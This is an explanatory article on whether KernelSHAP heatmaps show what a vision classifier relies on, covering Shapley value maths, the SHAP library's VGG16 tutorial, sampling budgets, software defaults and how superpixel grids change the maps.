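# Do KernelSHAP maps show what a vision model relies on?

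## What a SHAP map is and what "relies on" can mean

KernelSHAP is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it, along with the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. For a photograph, the result is usually a heatmap, with one colour for regions that pushed the model's output up and another for regions that pushed it down. Researchers publish these heatmaps to show what a model relied on, such as whether it used the wolf or the snow behind it, or the tumour or the hospital's stamp in the corner. Whether a map can show that depends on what its numbers represent and what "relies on" means. The phrase is used in at least three senses, and a SHAP map bears directly on only one of them.

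### From photograph to game

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a list of numbers, one for each class it can predict, such as cat, dog or chainsaw. These numbers start as logits, which can be negative, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities that sum to one. An attribution map explains one number from the list, for one picture, by giving each region of the image a share of that number.

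To work out the shares, the analyst divides the image into cells, which are either grid squares or superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similarly coloured pixels grouped by an algorithm). The analyst then hides some of the cells, runs the classifier on the resulting image, and repeats this with other combinations. Each set of visible cells is called a coalition, a term from game theory, with the cells as players. An ordinary classifier has no input for "missing", so the analyst replaces the hidden cells with a filling called the background, which may be black, grey, a blur, or plausible invented content.

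The value function, v, assigns a number to each coalition. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses a common one for images, which keeps the visible part, replaces everything else with a fixed background, and takes the logit for the class under study. That class stays the same for every coalition, even when the classifier would label the partly hidden image differently.

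### A three-cell example

Suppose a picture of a cat has only three cells. A is the head, B is the body and C is a strip of lawn. The score is the probability of "cat", and the classifier gives these results:

| Visible cells | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Revealing everything lifts the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so there is 0.8 to share out. How much of it belongs to the head? Reveal the head on an otherwise hidden picture and the score rises by 0.4. Reveal it when the body is already visible and the score rises by 0.7. Neither answer is wrong. The Shapley value of a cell is its average effect over all the orders in which the cells can appear, and with three cells there are six:

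| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |

The same calculation for n cells, with N for the full set, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

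The term in brackets is what cell i adds to a coalition S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. When i is the head (A) and S contains only the body (B), the fraction is 1/6, because only one of the six orders, B, A, C, fits.

Cruder ways of assigning credit don't sum to the correct total, which is 0.8 here. Hiding one cell at a time from the full picture gives the head 0.7 and the body 0.4, for a total of 1.1. Revealing each cell on its own gives them 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Both totals are wrong because of the 0.3 that the head and body produce only together. The Shapley value splits this 0.3 equally, giving the head 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 and the body 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25.

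Eight runs of the classifier are enough to compute the shares exactly in this example. A seven-by-seven grid has 49 cells and about 560 trillion coalitions, so KernelSHAP estimates the shares by fitting a regression to a sample of coalitions.

### The properties, and where they stop

The Shapley value is valued for four properties. The shares sum to the total, here 0.8 (efficiency). Two cells that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares (symmetry). A cell that never changes the score, whatever else is visible, gets zero, as the lawn does (the null-player property). If one value function is the sum of two others, each cell's share is the sum of its shares under those two (additivity), so the map for the average of two models' scores is the average of their two maps.

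The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of sharing has all four properties in every game. Sarpong and Commey (2026) go through the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the cat picture is enough to illustrate it. Apart from the starting score of 0.1, the game is a sum of three simple games: one adds 0.4 whenever the head is visible, one adds 0.1 whenever the body is, and one adds 0.3 when both are. In each simple game, the cells that don't affect the score get nothing, by the null-player property, and the cells that do must get equal shares, by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, a cell's share in the full game is the sum of its shares in the simple ones. Any game on any number of cells can be split up this way, though some of the amounts may be negative.

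This theorem is valid, but people use it to support claims it doesn't prove. It concerns how to divide a total once the game is fixed. Lundberg and Lee prove a version with slightly different properties, in which the solution is unique "for a given simplified input mapping". This mapping turns a list of visible and hidden cells into a picture. It includes the cells and the background, both of which the analyst chooses before the theorem applies.

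In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sort 26 explanation methods by three independent decisions: how to remove part of the input, which output to measure, and how to summarise the effects. The Shapley value is one way to summarise the effects. Two people can compute correct Shapley values for the same classifier and photograph and get different maps because they divided the image differently or filled the removed regions with a different colour.

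A map also depends on which output it explains and on that output's scale. A cell that supports "cat" may count against "dog", so each map is for one class. If the analyst of the cat picture uses log-odds instead of probabilities, the head's share of the total falls slightly, from 69% to 66%, even though the classifier and the photograph are the same.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging over the likely values of the hidden features, given the visible ones. Because this is hard to compute, they simplify it by assuming first that the features are independent and then that the model is linear. Replacing the hidden features with a single fixed value makes sense only under both assumptions. Neither is close to true here, since neighbouring patches of a photograph depend on each other and a deep network is not linear. The fixed-value version can still be defended as the exact Shapley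 value of a different game, and it has the advantage that a cell the classifier ignores always gets zero. Under the original definition, as *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out, an ignored cell may still receive credit.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should publish them with the heatmap. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more critical in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that using Shapley values to measure feature importance creates mathematical problems, that fixing these problems introduces further complications such as causal reasoning, and that Shapley values do not naturally suit what people want from an explanation.

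### Three meanings of "relies on"

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces Shapley values as a way to score features "according to how the model relies on them", a typical use of the phrase. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report a common assumption that attribution scores reveal "what models have learned". These are different claims, so it helps to name them.

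*Output reliance* means that altering the region changes the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives a clear example, using photographs of chainsaws and wood. The researchers trained small classifiers on top of a frozen vision model, steering one towards the wood and another towards the saw. Masking the wood cut the wood-steered classifier's chainsaw logit by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. For the saw-steered classifier, masking the saw cut the logit by about 63%, and masking the wood raised it. The researchers also masked patches of equal area elsewhere in the picture, to check whether masking any area of that size would lower the logit.

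*Learned reliance* means that the model learned to use the cue in training because it helped to predict the label. The standard example of such a shortcut is a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. Evidence of learned reliance comes from the training data and from behaviour over many images, such as whether accuracy falls when the link between watermark and label is broken. Output reliance on one photograph does not establish learned reliance, because a sticker unlike anything in the training set can lower the score by being strange or by covering an ear.

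*Internal reliance* means that the network represents the cue somewhere in its layers and uses that representation to compute the score. Researchers can easily make this claim by accident because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes, they use "feature" both for a property of the input and for a component inside the model. The claim requires much stronger evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that reading a concept off a network's activations shows only that the concept is decodable, not that the network uses it.

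Intervening inside the network can mislead too. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a component of a small language model that other researchers had tied to declining questions about unfamiliar names. The component made the model decline when it was pushed far beyond its normal values, but had almost no effect at values that occur on natural inputs. The same worry applies to probing a vision model with pictures it would never normally receive.

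A SHAP map measures a version of output reliance. It cannot separate the other two kinds, because KernelSHAP uses only inputs and outputs. If two networks return the same scores for every possible picture, their exact SHAP maps are identical, even if the networks compute those scores differently or were trained differently. Sarpong and Commey call this property implementation invariance and list it as a virtue, which it is for many purposes. But it also means that any conclusion about a model's training history or inner workings needs evidence beyond the map.

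Even as a measure of output reliance, the map is odd. The head's share in the cat picture is 0.55, but revealing the head always changes the score by either 0.4 or 0.7, depending on which other parts are visible. The share is an average over mostly half-hidden pictures, while a reader usually has the whole photograph in mind.

### Faithful or just plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A map that highlights a cat's face is plausible, but if the classifier relies on the lawn, a faithful map should highlight the lawn, even if that looks wrong to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether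 an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

They also name the original SHAP paper among those that conflate the two. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in two toy problems. In one, a sickness score is 5 with only one of fever and cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. SHAP values agreed with people's answers much better than the rival methods did. The criticism seems a little unfair to this experiment, because the participants knew the rule and were not just judging how a picture looked. But the result shows that Shapley's way of dividing credit matches common intuition when everyone knows how the score is produced. Nobody knows how a deep image classifier produces its score, so the result is weak support for trusting a heatmap of one.

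Testing faithfulness directly is hard because we can't observe the model's reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use proxies, each with its own assumptions. One of these, listed by Jacovi and Goldberg, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Exact SHAP maps automatically pass any test based on this idea, but someone interested in what a model relies on internally has good reason to reject the assumption.

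*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more concrete definition, in which faithfulness is relative to a stated family of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within some tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. In the cat picture, even exact Shapley values may not meet the first condition. Adding the shares to the starting score of 0.1 predicts 0.65 for the head alone, where the classifier gives 0.5, and 0.35 for the body alone, where it gives 0.2. Showing the lawn as well changes none of these figures, so the predictions are off by 0.15 on four of the eight coalitions used to compute the Shapley values. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat that as a matter of degree, since any summary loses something, and they think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable.

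The condition on training is the more worrying one for photographs. If a classifier was trained only on whole pictures, its training included none with black squares painted over them, yet its SHAP map is computed almost entirely from its scores on such pictures.

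## The tutorial map of an apple and a strawberry: how KernelSHAP works

Lundberg and Lee published their method with a Python library, also called SHAP. One of its tutorial notebooks explains a classifier's output for a photograph of an apple and a strawberry by running the classifier on a thousand partly hidden copies of the photograph. The classifier is VGG16, a network from 2014 that returns a probability for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The notebook is short, but it contains every choice a KernelSHAP map requires, some of them as a single number.

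### Fifty switches

The first step divides the photograph into superpixels, using an algorithm called SLIC with a target of 50. SLIC may return slightly more or fewer, but the rest of the code assumes exactly 50. If SLIC returns only 47, three of the 50 cells contain no pixels, so their true share is zero.

The next step defines the value function, v, which takes a row of 50 ones and zeros, one for each superpixel. The function leaves a superpixel unchanged if its entry is one, and turns it white if its entry is zero, by setting red, green and blue to their maximum of 255 in every pixel. It then runs VGG16 on the resulting image and returns the probabilities.

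The analyst passes this function to the library, along with a row of 50 zeros as the background, and asks for an explanation of a row of 50 ones. According to the SHAP documentation, the library simulates a missing feature by substituting the value from the background data. Here that value is zero, which only means "off". The analyst's own function applies the white paint, so someone who reads only the library call will see a background of zero and could easily mistake it for black.

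The notebook then sets the number of runs to 1,000. The library chooses 1,000 rows of ones and zeros, collects VGG16's scores for them, and fits a linear model for each class. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The notebook's last few lines colour each superpixel by its coefficient, for the classes with the highest probabilities. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same colour, so the map can't show anything finer than a superpixel.

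When KernelSHAP explains probabilities, hiding the apple can affect the score for "strawberry" even if the network's logit for strawberry does not change. If the probability of "apple" falls, the probabilities of other classes must rise by the same total amount, and "strawberry" may be one of them. The apple's cells can then get negative values in the map for "strawberry".

### The regression

Section one's formula for the Shapley value averages over orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same answer. With M for the number of cells, it finds the values of φ that minimise

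$$\sum_{S} \pi(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The term in square brackets is the gap between the classifier's score for a coalition and the linear model's prediction. That prediction is a starting value plus the shares of the visible cells. The weight π, the Shapley kernel, depends only on how many cells are visible. With 50 cells, a coalition that shows one cell has a weight of 0.02. The weight is 48 times smaller for a coalition that shows two cells, and about 32 trillion times smaller for one that shows 25. Mid-sized coalitions still matter as a group, because there are 126 trillion ways to show 25 cells out of 50. The kernel is also symmetric, so a coalition that hides one cell has the same weight as one that shows only one.

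When no cells or all cells are visible, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The fit can't tolerate any error at those two points, so they become constraints:

$$\phi_0=v(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=v(N)$$

In the tutorial, the first constraint sets the starting value to VGG16's probability for a blank white rectangle. The second makes the shares add up to the difference between that probability and the one for the whole photograph. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns. Some programmers instead replace infinity with a large number. A small demonstration notebook from SHAP uses 10,000, and Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework, uses a million.

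The cat picture shows why the regression works. With three cells, the six coalitions between "none" and "all" have equal weights. Showing the head alone raises the score by 0.4, which suggests a share of 0.4. Showing everything except the head raises it by 0.1, which suggests a share of 0.7, because the three shares must sum to 0.8. The mean of these two estimates, 0.55, minimizes the total squared error. The body's estimates are 0.1 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.25, and the lawn's are both zero. The three means equal the Shapley values calculated from the six orders.

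Now suppose the analyst can't afford all six coalitions. The classifier, the picture and the two end points stay the same, and only the sample changes:

| Coalitions in the sample | Head | Body | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A; B; C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A, B; A, C; B, C | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| A; B, C; B; A, C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, the lawn gets a share of 0.10, although it never affects the score. The fit had to distribute the 0.3 that the head and body produce together, and without any coalition of two cells it spread that amount evenly. In the third row, the lawn gets a negative share for the opposite reason. A heatmap would colour the lawn in both cases, and a reader might well find an explanation for either colour. All four rows add up to 0.80 because the constraint forces them to, so a correct sum is no evidence that a map's values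 are accurate.

### The same fit with LIME's weights

KernelSHAP is a modification of LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. Like KernelSHAP, LIME switches superpixels on and off and fits a linear model to the scores. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with an average of neighbouring pixels, gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original, and penalises complex explanations. Its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb.

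The weights affect the shares even when the sample includes every coalition. Suppose the analyst of the cat picture halves a coalition's weight for each hidden cell and drops the two constraints. This rule is similar to LIME's but simpler. The best fit gives the head 0.60, the body 0.30 and the lawn nothing. The shares add up to 0.90 instead of 0.80, and the linear model predicts about 0.87 for the whole picture, while the classifier gives 0.90. If the weights fall off more steeply, the shares of the head and body approach 0.7 and 0.4, the results of hiding one cell at a time.

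Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights break at least one of two properties. The explanation may not match the score of the whole picture, or a cell's share may fall when the model changes so that the cell contributes more. Both complaints are reasonable, but someone who wants to know what small changes to the photograph would do may prefer weights concentrated on nearly whole pictures. The Shapley kernel gives nearly blank pictures just as much weight as nearly whole ones.

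### A thousand runs out of a quadrillion

Fifty cells have 2^50 coalitions, or about 1.13 quadrillion. Running VGG16 on all of them would take nearly 36,000 years at a thousand pictures a second. The notebook uses 1,000 runs, so the choice of coalitions matters a good deal.

*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes how the library chooses coalitions. It starts with those that show only one cell or hide only one, and works towards the middle sizes. It includes every coalition of a given size if random sampling within the budget would be expected to draw each of them at least once. It fills the rest of the budget by sampling randomly from the remaining sizes.

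The tutorial's 50 cells give 100 coalitions that show only one cell or hide only one, and together these carry about 23% of the kernel's weight. A thousand random draws would reach each of them 2.3 times on average, so the library includes all 100, which leaves 900 runs. Another 2,450 coalitions show exactly two cells or hide exactly two. The 900 draws would reach each of these only 0.06 times on average, so the library samples from the remaining coalitions instead of including them all. The sample contains only about 135 of the 2,450. Including all 2,450 would take roughly 16,400 runs in total.

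The library also draws coalitions in pairs, matching each one with its complement, which shows exactly the cells that the first one hides. Because both have equal weight, the fitted shares depend only on the difference between their two scores. In the last row of the cat table, two such pairs (four coalitions) give the exact answer.

This result has a mathematical explanation. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired sampling is exact when no effect involves more than two cells and the sample is large enough to determine the shares. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, explained why pairing also helps in other games by proving that the paired fit gives the same Shapley estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of cells. In the tutorial, the analyst gets these estimates without fitting the 1,225 extra terms.

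The 100 coalitions that the library always includes in the tutorial form 50 complementary pairs. If VGG16's response to white patches involved no interactions among three or more cells, those 100 runs and the two end points would be enough to calculate exact Shapley values, and the other 900 runs would change almost nothing. Those 900 are there to capture interactions among larger groups, for example when the network recognises a strawberry only if several of its cells are visible.

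Pairing doesn't guarantee accuracy for such groups. For example, suppose a three-cell picture scores 1 when every cell is visible and 0 otherwise. Each cell's Shapley value is 1/3, but the two pairs from the last row of the table would give the head and the body 1/2 each and the lawn 0.

In practice, pairing usually makes the estimates more accurate. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) compares paired and unpaired versions of a related regression at 10,000 runs and finds that the paired version has a smaller error on every dataset. *Adalina* (2026) gives an exact condition for when pairing helps the estimators it studies, taking into account the computation the second run requires, and shows that pairing can make estimates worse when the condition fails. Olsen and Jullum also found that version 0.46.0 of the library skips the pairing when exactly half the cells are visible, which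 can only happen with an even number of cells, such as 50. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. It affects only about 1% of the tutorial's random draws, so it hardly matters here.

### How far off a sampled map can be

If the analyst reruns the notebook with different random draws, the maps will differ. The spread between them is the estimator's variance, and any gap between their average and the true values is its bias. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured both by estimating the SHAP values for one prediction from a census-income dataset 250 times, and found that nearly all the error was variance. They also built a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but its estimates varied much more, so they recommend the original.

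Mayer and Wüthrich point out that KernelSHAP can't be strictly unbiased, because a random sample may contain too few different coalitions to determine the shares, which leaves no single estimate to average. This is mostly a technicality at 1,000 runs, but it matters at the very small numbers of runs that some software uses by default.

Their more useful result is that, for plain random sampling, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. By that rule, halving the error of a 1,000-run map takes 4,000 runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000. They also derive a formula for the size of the error, which worked well in a test with 1,000 repetitions, even at 256 draws. But the test game had four players and only 14 coalitions to sample. With 50 cells and a deep network, the formula might need far more draws to be reliable.

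The notebook's map has no error bars. Covert and Lee noted that users of KernelSHAP had no guidance on how many runs to use, and developed a way to estimate the variance during sampling and forecast when the values will settle. A cruder check is to run the notebook a few times with different random seeds and see which superpixels change colour.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of coalitions KernelSHAP needs. In ordinary KernelSHAP, a coalition drawn twice counts double in the fit, which adds noise. Olsen and Jullum replace that count with its expected value, given that the coalition was drawn at least once. In their experiments on tables of data, their best method needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library for the same accuracy. In a later paper, *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) restate this as needing "only 5% to 50% of the coalitions", which would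 be a much larger saving than the original paper reports. The tutorial would gain little either way, because with so many coalitions to choose from, only about two of its random draws would be repeats.

Another option is to change which coalitions the sampler favours. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend a scheme from earlier work by Musco and Witter, which for KernelSHAP makes every number of visible cells equally likely. Coalitions that show only one cell or hide only one would then make up about 4% of the draws, instead of 23%. Musco and Witter proved that the number of runs needed for a nearly optimal linear fit grows only slightly faster than the number of cells. This guarantee is relative to the best possible linear fit, so it is weaker when the cells interact strongly and no linear model fits well. Learned estimators such as FastSHAP avoid sampling for each new picture by training a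 second network to predict the shares.

### Default budgets

The tutorial uses fewer runs than the library's default, which is twice the number of cells plus 2,048. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation, for the company's Alibi library, gives the same default. Captum's *KernelShap* page lists a default of 25 runs in the function's definition but 50 in the text below it. PnPXAI's *KernelShap*, part of another explanation toolkit, also defaults to 25, and its automatic tuning is limited to values between 10 and 50. DIANNA's tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Binary MNIST Model using KernelSHAP*, which explains a classifier of handwritten digits, sets the number of superpixels to about 200 and the number of runs to 1,000.

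| Setting | Cells | Runs | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 notebook | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Default in SHAP and Alibi | 50 | 2,148 | 43 |
| DIANNA tutorial | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Default in Captum and PnPXAI | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |

The last row shows that Captum's default of 25 runs is too few for 50 cells. Two of the runs go to the fully visible and fully hidden pictures, which leaves 23 scores to determine 50 shares. Infinitely many sets of shares fit those scores perfectly, and the software returns one of them. Captum's documentation advises grouping pixels into a few superpixels, and its own example uses 200 runs for 16 cells. But an analyst who accepts the default with a 50-cell image still gets a normal-looking heatmap.

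The DIANNA settings are less extreme but still provide few samples for the number of cells. Under the allocation rule that Olsen and Jullum describe, 200 cells require a budget of about 2,340 to guarantee that the sample includes every coalition that shows or hides a single cell. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 runs to explain digits of at most 784 pixels each. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features and samples only when there are more.

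The SHAP library also offers other algorithms for images. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* covers a task similar to the one in the apple and strawberry notebook without using KernelSHAP.

### Errors that more runs don't fix

A default setting may cause one of the largest errors in the tutorial map. Before the final fit, the library selects which features to keep using the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP has kept ten features by default, and the notebook doesn't override this. In a current installation, each class's map therefore colours at most ten of the 50 superpixels and leaves the rest blank.

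The values of the ten remaining superpixels must still add up to the whole change in probability, so they include whatever belonged to the other 40. A blank superpixel on the strawberry may have a real effect that ranked eleventh. Raising the budget to a million runs would still leave ten. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to decide how many features to keep whenever the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions, which is true of any practical sample with 50 superpixels. The same notebook can therefore produce a different map after a software update. Analysts can turn the selection off, and Seldon's documentation lists 0 and False as the settings that do this in Alibi.

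More runs also do nothing about the white paint. The two simplifying assumptions that Lundberg and Lee make, independence and then linearity, are the two approximate steps below, where f is the model, x_S the visible part of the picture and X the hidden part:

$$E[f(x_S,X)\mid x_S]\;\approx\;E[f(x_S,X)]\;\approx\;f(x_S,E[X])$$

Suppose the hidden cell is in the middle of the strawberry. The first expression, which defines SHAP values, averages the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the red, seeded skin around it. Almost all of these patches would be more strawberry. The second averages the output over patches from the same position in other photographs, such as sky or a sleeve, regardless of the surroundings. The third uses a single picture, with the gap filled by the average of those patches from other photographs. Fumagalli and colleagues list these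 as three separate games, called conditional, marginal and baseline, each with its own Shapley values.

Both steps fail for photographs. Jullum and colleagues warn that the first makes analysts run the model on implausible combinations absent from its training data, where its output "holds little practical relevance". The second fails because VGG16's output for a smooth, brownish average of a thousand patches can be far from the average of its outputs for the individual patches.

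The notebook departs even from the last expression, because it replaces hidden pixels with white instead of their average. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, where both approximations are exact, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Using 255 instead of the average changes that difference, so filling with white would generally give the wrong SHAP values even for a model that satisfies every assumption.

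An analyst could try to estimate the first expression instead. Jullum and colleagues' software does this for tabular data by estimating how the features depend on each other. Photographs would require a second model to fill the gaps with likely content, and the map would depend on that model as well as on VGG16.

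## Changing the grid: how the number and shape of cells alter the map

The tutorial's code sets the number of superpixels to 50, but an analyst could just as easily choose 20 or 200. The total to be divided among the superpixels stays the same, because the whole photograph and the blank white rectangle are the same on any grid. But the number of superpixels changes how the Shapley value divides that total, which affects more than the map's sharpness.

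### Merging two cells

Suppose a picture has three cells, A, B and C, and the classifier's score is 1 if at least two of them are visible and 0 otherwise. The cells are interchangeable, so each gets a share of 1/3. If a coarser grid merges A and B into one cell, the score is 1 when that cell is visible and 0 when it is hidden, whether or not C is visible. The merged cell therefore gets a share of 1 and C gets 0.

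Both maps show correct Shapley values for the same classifier and picture, but C appears to matter as much as A on the finer grid and not at all on the coarser one. The maps differ because C affects the score only when exactly one of A and B is visible, which never happens on the coarser grid.

Not every merger has this effect. In the cat picture from section one, the head's share is 0.55 and the body's is 0.25. If they become one cell, its share is 0.80, exactly their sum. The reason lies in the simple games that make up the cat picture. A simple game that needs t cells to be visible gives each of them 1/t of its amount. If two of those cells merge, their joint fraction goes from 2/t to 1/(t−1). The two fractions are equal when t is 2, the largest group in the cat picture. When t is 3, the joint fraction falls from 2/3 to 1/2. (In the three-cell majority game it rises instead, because the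 simple game that needs all three cells has a negative amount, −2.)

Merging cells can mislead even when the merged cell's share equals the sum of the separate shares. If the analyst puts the cat's body and the strip of lawn in one cell, that cell's share is 0.25. All of it is due to the body, but the heatmap gives the lawn the same colour.

### A pattern cut into pieces

Splitting cells can change which part of the image ranks highest. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its score only if a whole strawberry is visible, and adds 0.5 for a small green leaf elsewhere in the picture. On a coarse grid, the strawberry fits inside one cell, which gets 1, while the leaf's cell gets 0.5. On a finer grid, the strawberry covers four cells, which get 0.25 each, while the leaf still fits inside one, so the leaf's cell now ranks highest.

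The strawberry's four cells still add up to 1, so a reader who summed them would rank the strawberry first. But a heatmap colours each cell by its own share, and some software displays only the highest-ranked cells. The strawberry can be split this way without a finer grid, because sliding the grid by half a cell can put the strawberry on a corner where four cells meet.

With LIME, the credit each cell gets falls even faster as a pattern is split across more cells. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyzes a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright enough, and 0 otherwise. Hidden cells are black, so hiding any cell that touches the shape makes the detector return 0. The paper proves that if the shape touches p cells, and LIME gives nearly equal weight to all coalitions, each of those cells gets about 1/2^(p−1).

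The result follows from LIME's sampling, which hides each cell with probability 1/2, so all p cells are visible with probability 1/2^p. Given that one of them is visible, this probability doubles to 1/2^(p−1). With equal weights, a cell's LIME coefficient is twice the difference between the average score when the cell is visible and the average score overall, so the coefficient is 1/2^(p−1).

| Cells the pattern touches | Shapley value of each | Sum | LIME coefficient of each | Sum |
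|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

With LIME, even added together, the strawberry's four cells show only half of its effect, exactly the same as the leaf's. Garreau and Mardaoui checked their formula on a handwritten digit, using 1,000 partly hidden copies and repeating the run five times, and the measured coefficients were close to the predictions. They find the result reassuring, since only the cells that touch the shape get credit. They also point out that the halving occurs even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second cell. The Shapley value is halved too, because the detector needs the sliver as much as the rest. A real network would usually still recognise a strawberry with a sliver missing, so its shares should be less even.

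### How many cells a budget can support

A finer grid also makes the map harder to estimate. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) analyses this problem by treating the set of cells that matter as a message sent over a noisy channel. Each run of the classifier on a partly hidden picture gives a little information about which cells matter, and the analyst has to reconstruct the set from the scores.

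If k of the d cells matter, identifying them takes log₂ of the number of possible sets, measured in bits. Dividing by the number of runs, T, gives the rate, which is the information each run has to supply. In the simplest version of the argument, the score is a sum of the visible cells' effects plus random noise, and this limits what one run can supply:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{T}\log_2\binom{d}{k},\qquad \text{information per run}\le\tfrac12\log_2\Bigl(1+\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\Bigr)$$

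The capacity is the most information that any choice of coalitions can supply per run. Karakaya and Ercetin adapt a classical theorem to show that if the rate is above capacity, the chance of identifying exactly the right set tends to zero with any method of analysis as the message and the number of runs grow together. Below capacity, a search through every possible set succeeds.

Suppose a tenth of the cells matter and the budget is 800 runs. With 60 cells, identifying the ones that matter takes about 26 bits of information, so each run has to supply 0.03 bits. With 10,000 pixels as cells, it takes about 4,700 bits, or nearly 6 per run, which would require the signal's variance to be more than 3,000 times the noise's.

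The paper illustrates this contrast with a standard test photograph of an astronaut. At 800 runs, a map with about 60 superpixels highlights the astronaut's face, but a map with about 10,000 separate pixels fails to locate it. In a second test, Karakaya and Ercetin fixed the budget at 300 runs and increased the number of superpixels. The map's correlation with the right answer stayed high with well under 150 superpixels, fell quickly as the number approached 300, and dropped towards zero beyond that.

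They could measure this correlation because they had built the model themselves and so knew the right answer. The model is a formula rather than a trained network. It adds up the brightness of the pixels in a rectangle around the face, then adds random noise. This is a clean test of estimation but an unusually easy one, because no cell's effect depends on any other cell.

The collapse near 300 cells has a simpler explanation than the information argument, which is probably not the main reason for it. A regression on 300 scores can't determine more than 300 shares, just as Captum's default of 25 runs can't determine the shares of 50 cells. The information argument takes the number of important cells as fixed, and in that case the information needed to identify them grows slowly as the grid gets finer. Picking 5 cells out of 50 takes 21 bits, and picking 5 out of 10,000 takes only 60. A face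 covers more cells on a finer grid, so the information needed to identify its cells grows faster than that.

The treatment of noise also limits the conclusion. A trained classifier normally gives the same picture the same score every time, so most of the "noise" in this model would be interactions between cells. Karakaya and Ercetin represent these interactions as Gaussian noise, which they describe as a worst case that gives a lower bound on capacity, but proving that recovery is impossible requires an upper bound. Their threshold is therefore a useful warning about real classifiers, not a proof that finer maps of them can't be recovered. The theorem also counts a set with one wrong cell as a complete failure, which is a stricter standard than someone reading a heatmap would apply.

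A smaller experiment, with 12 cells of which two matter, separates the limits of the data from the limits of the method. A search through all 66 pairs began to find the right two cells at about the predicted number of runs. The lasso, which stands in for LIME, needed more runs, and ordinary least squares, which stands in for KernelSHAP, needed the most.

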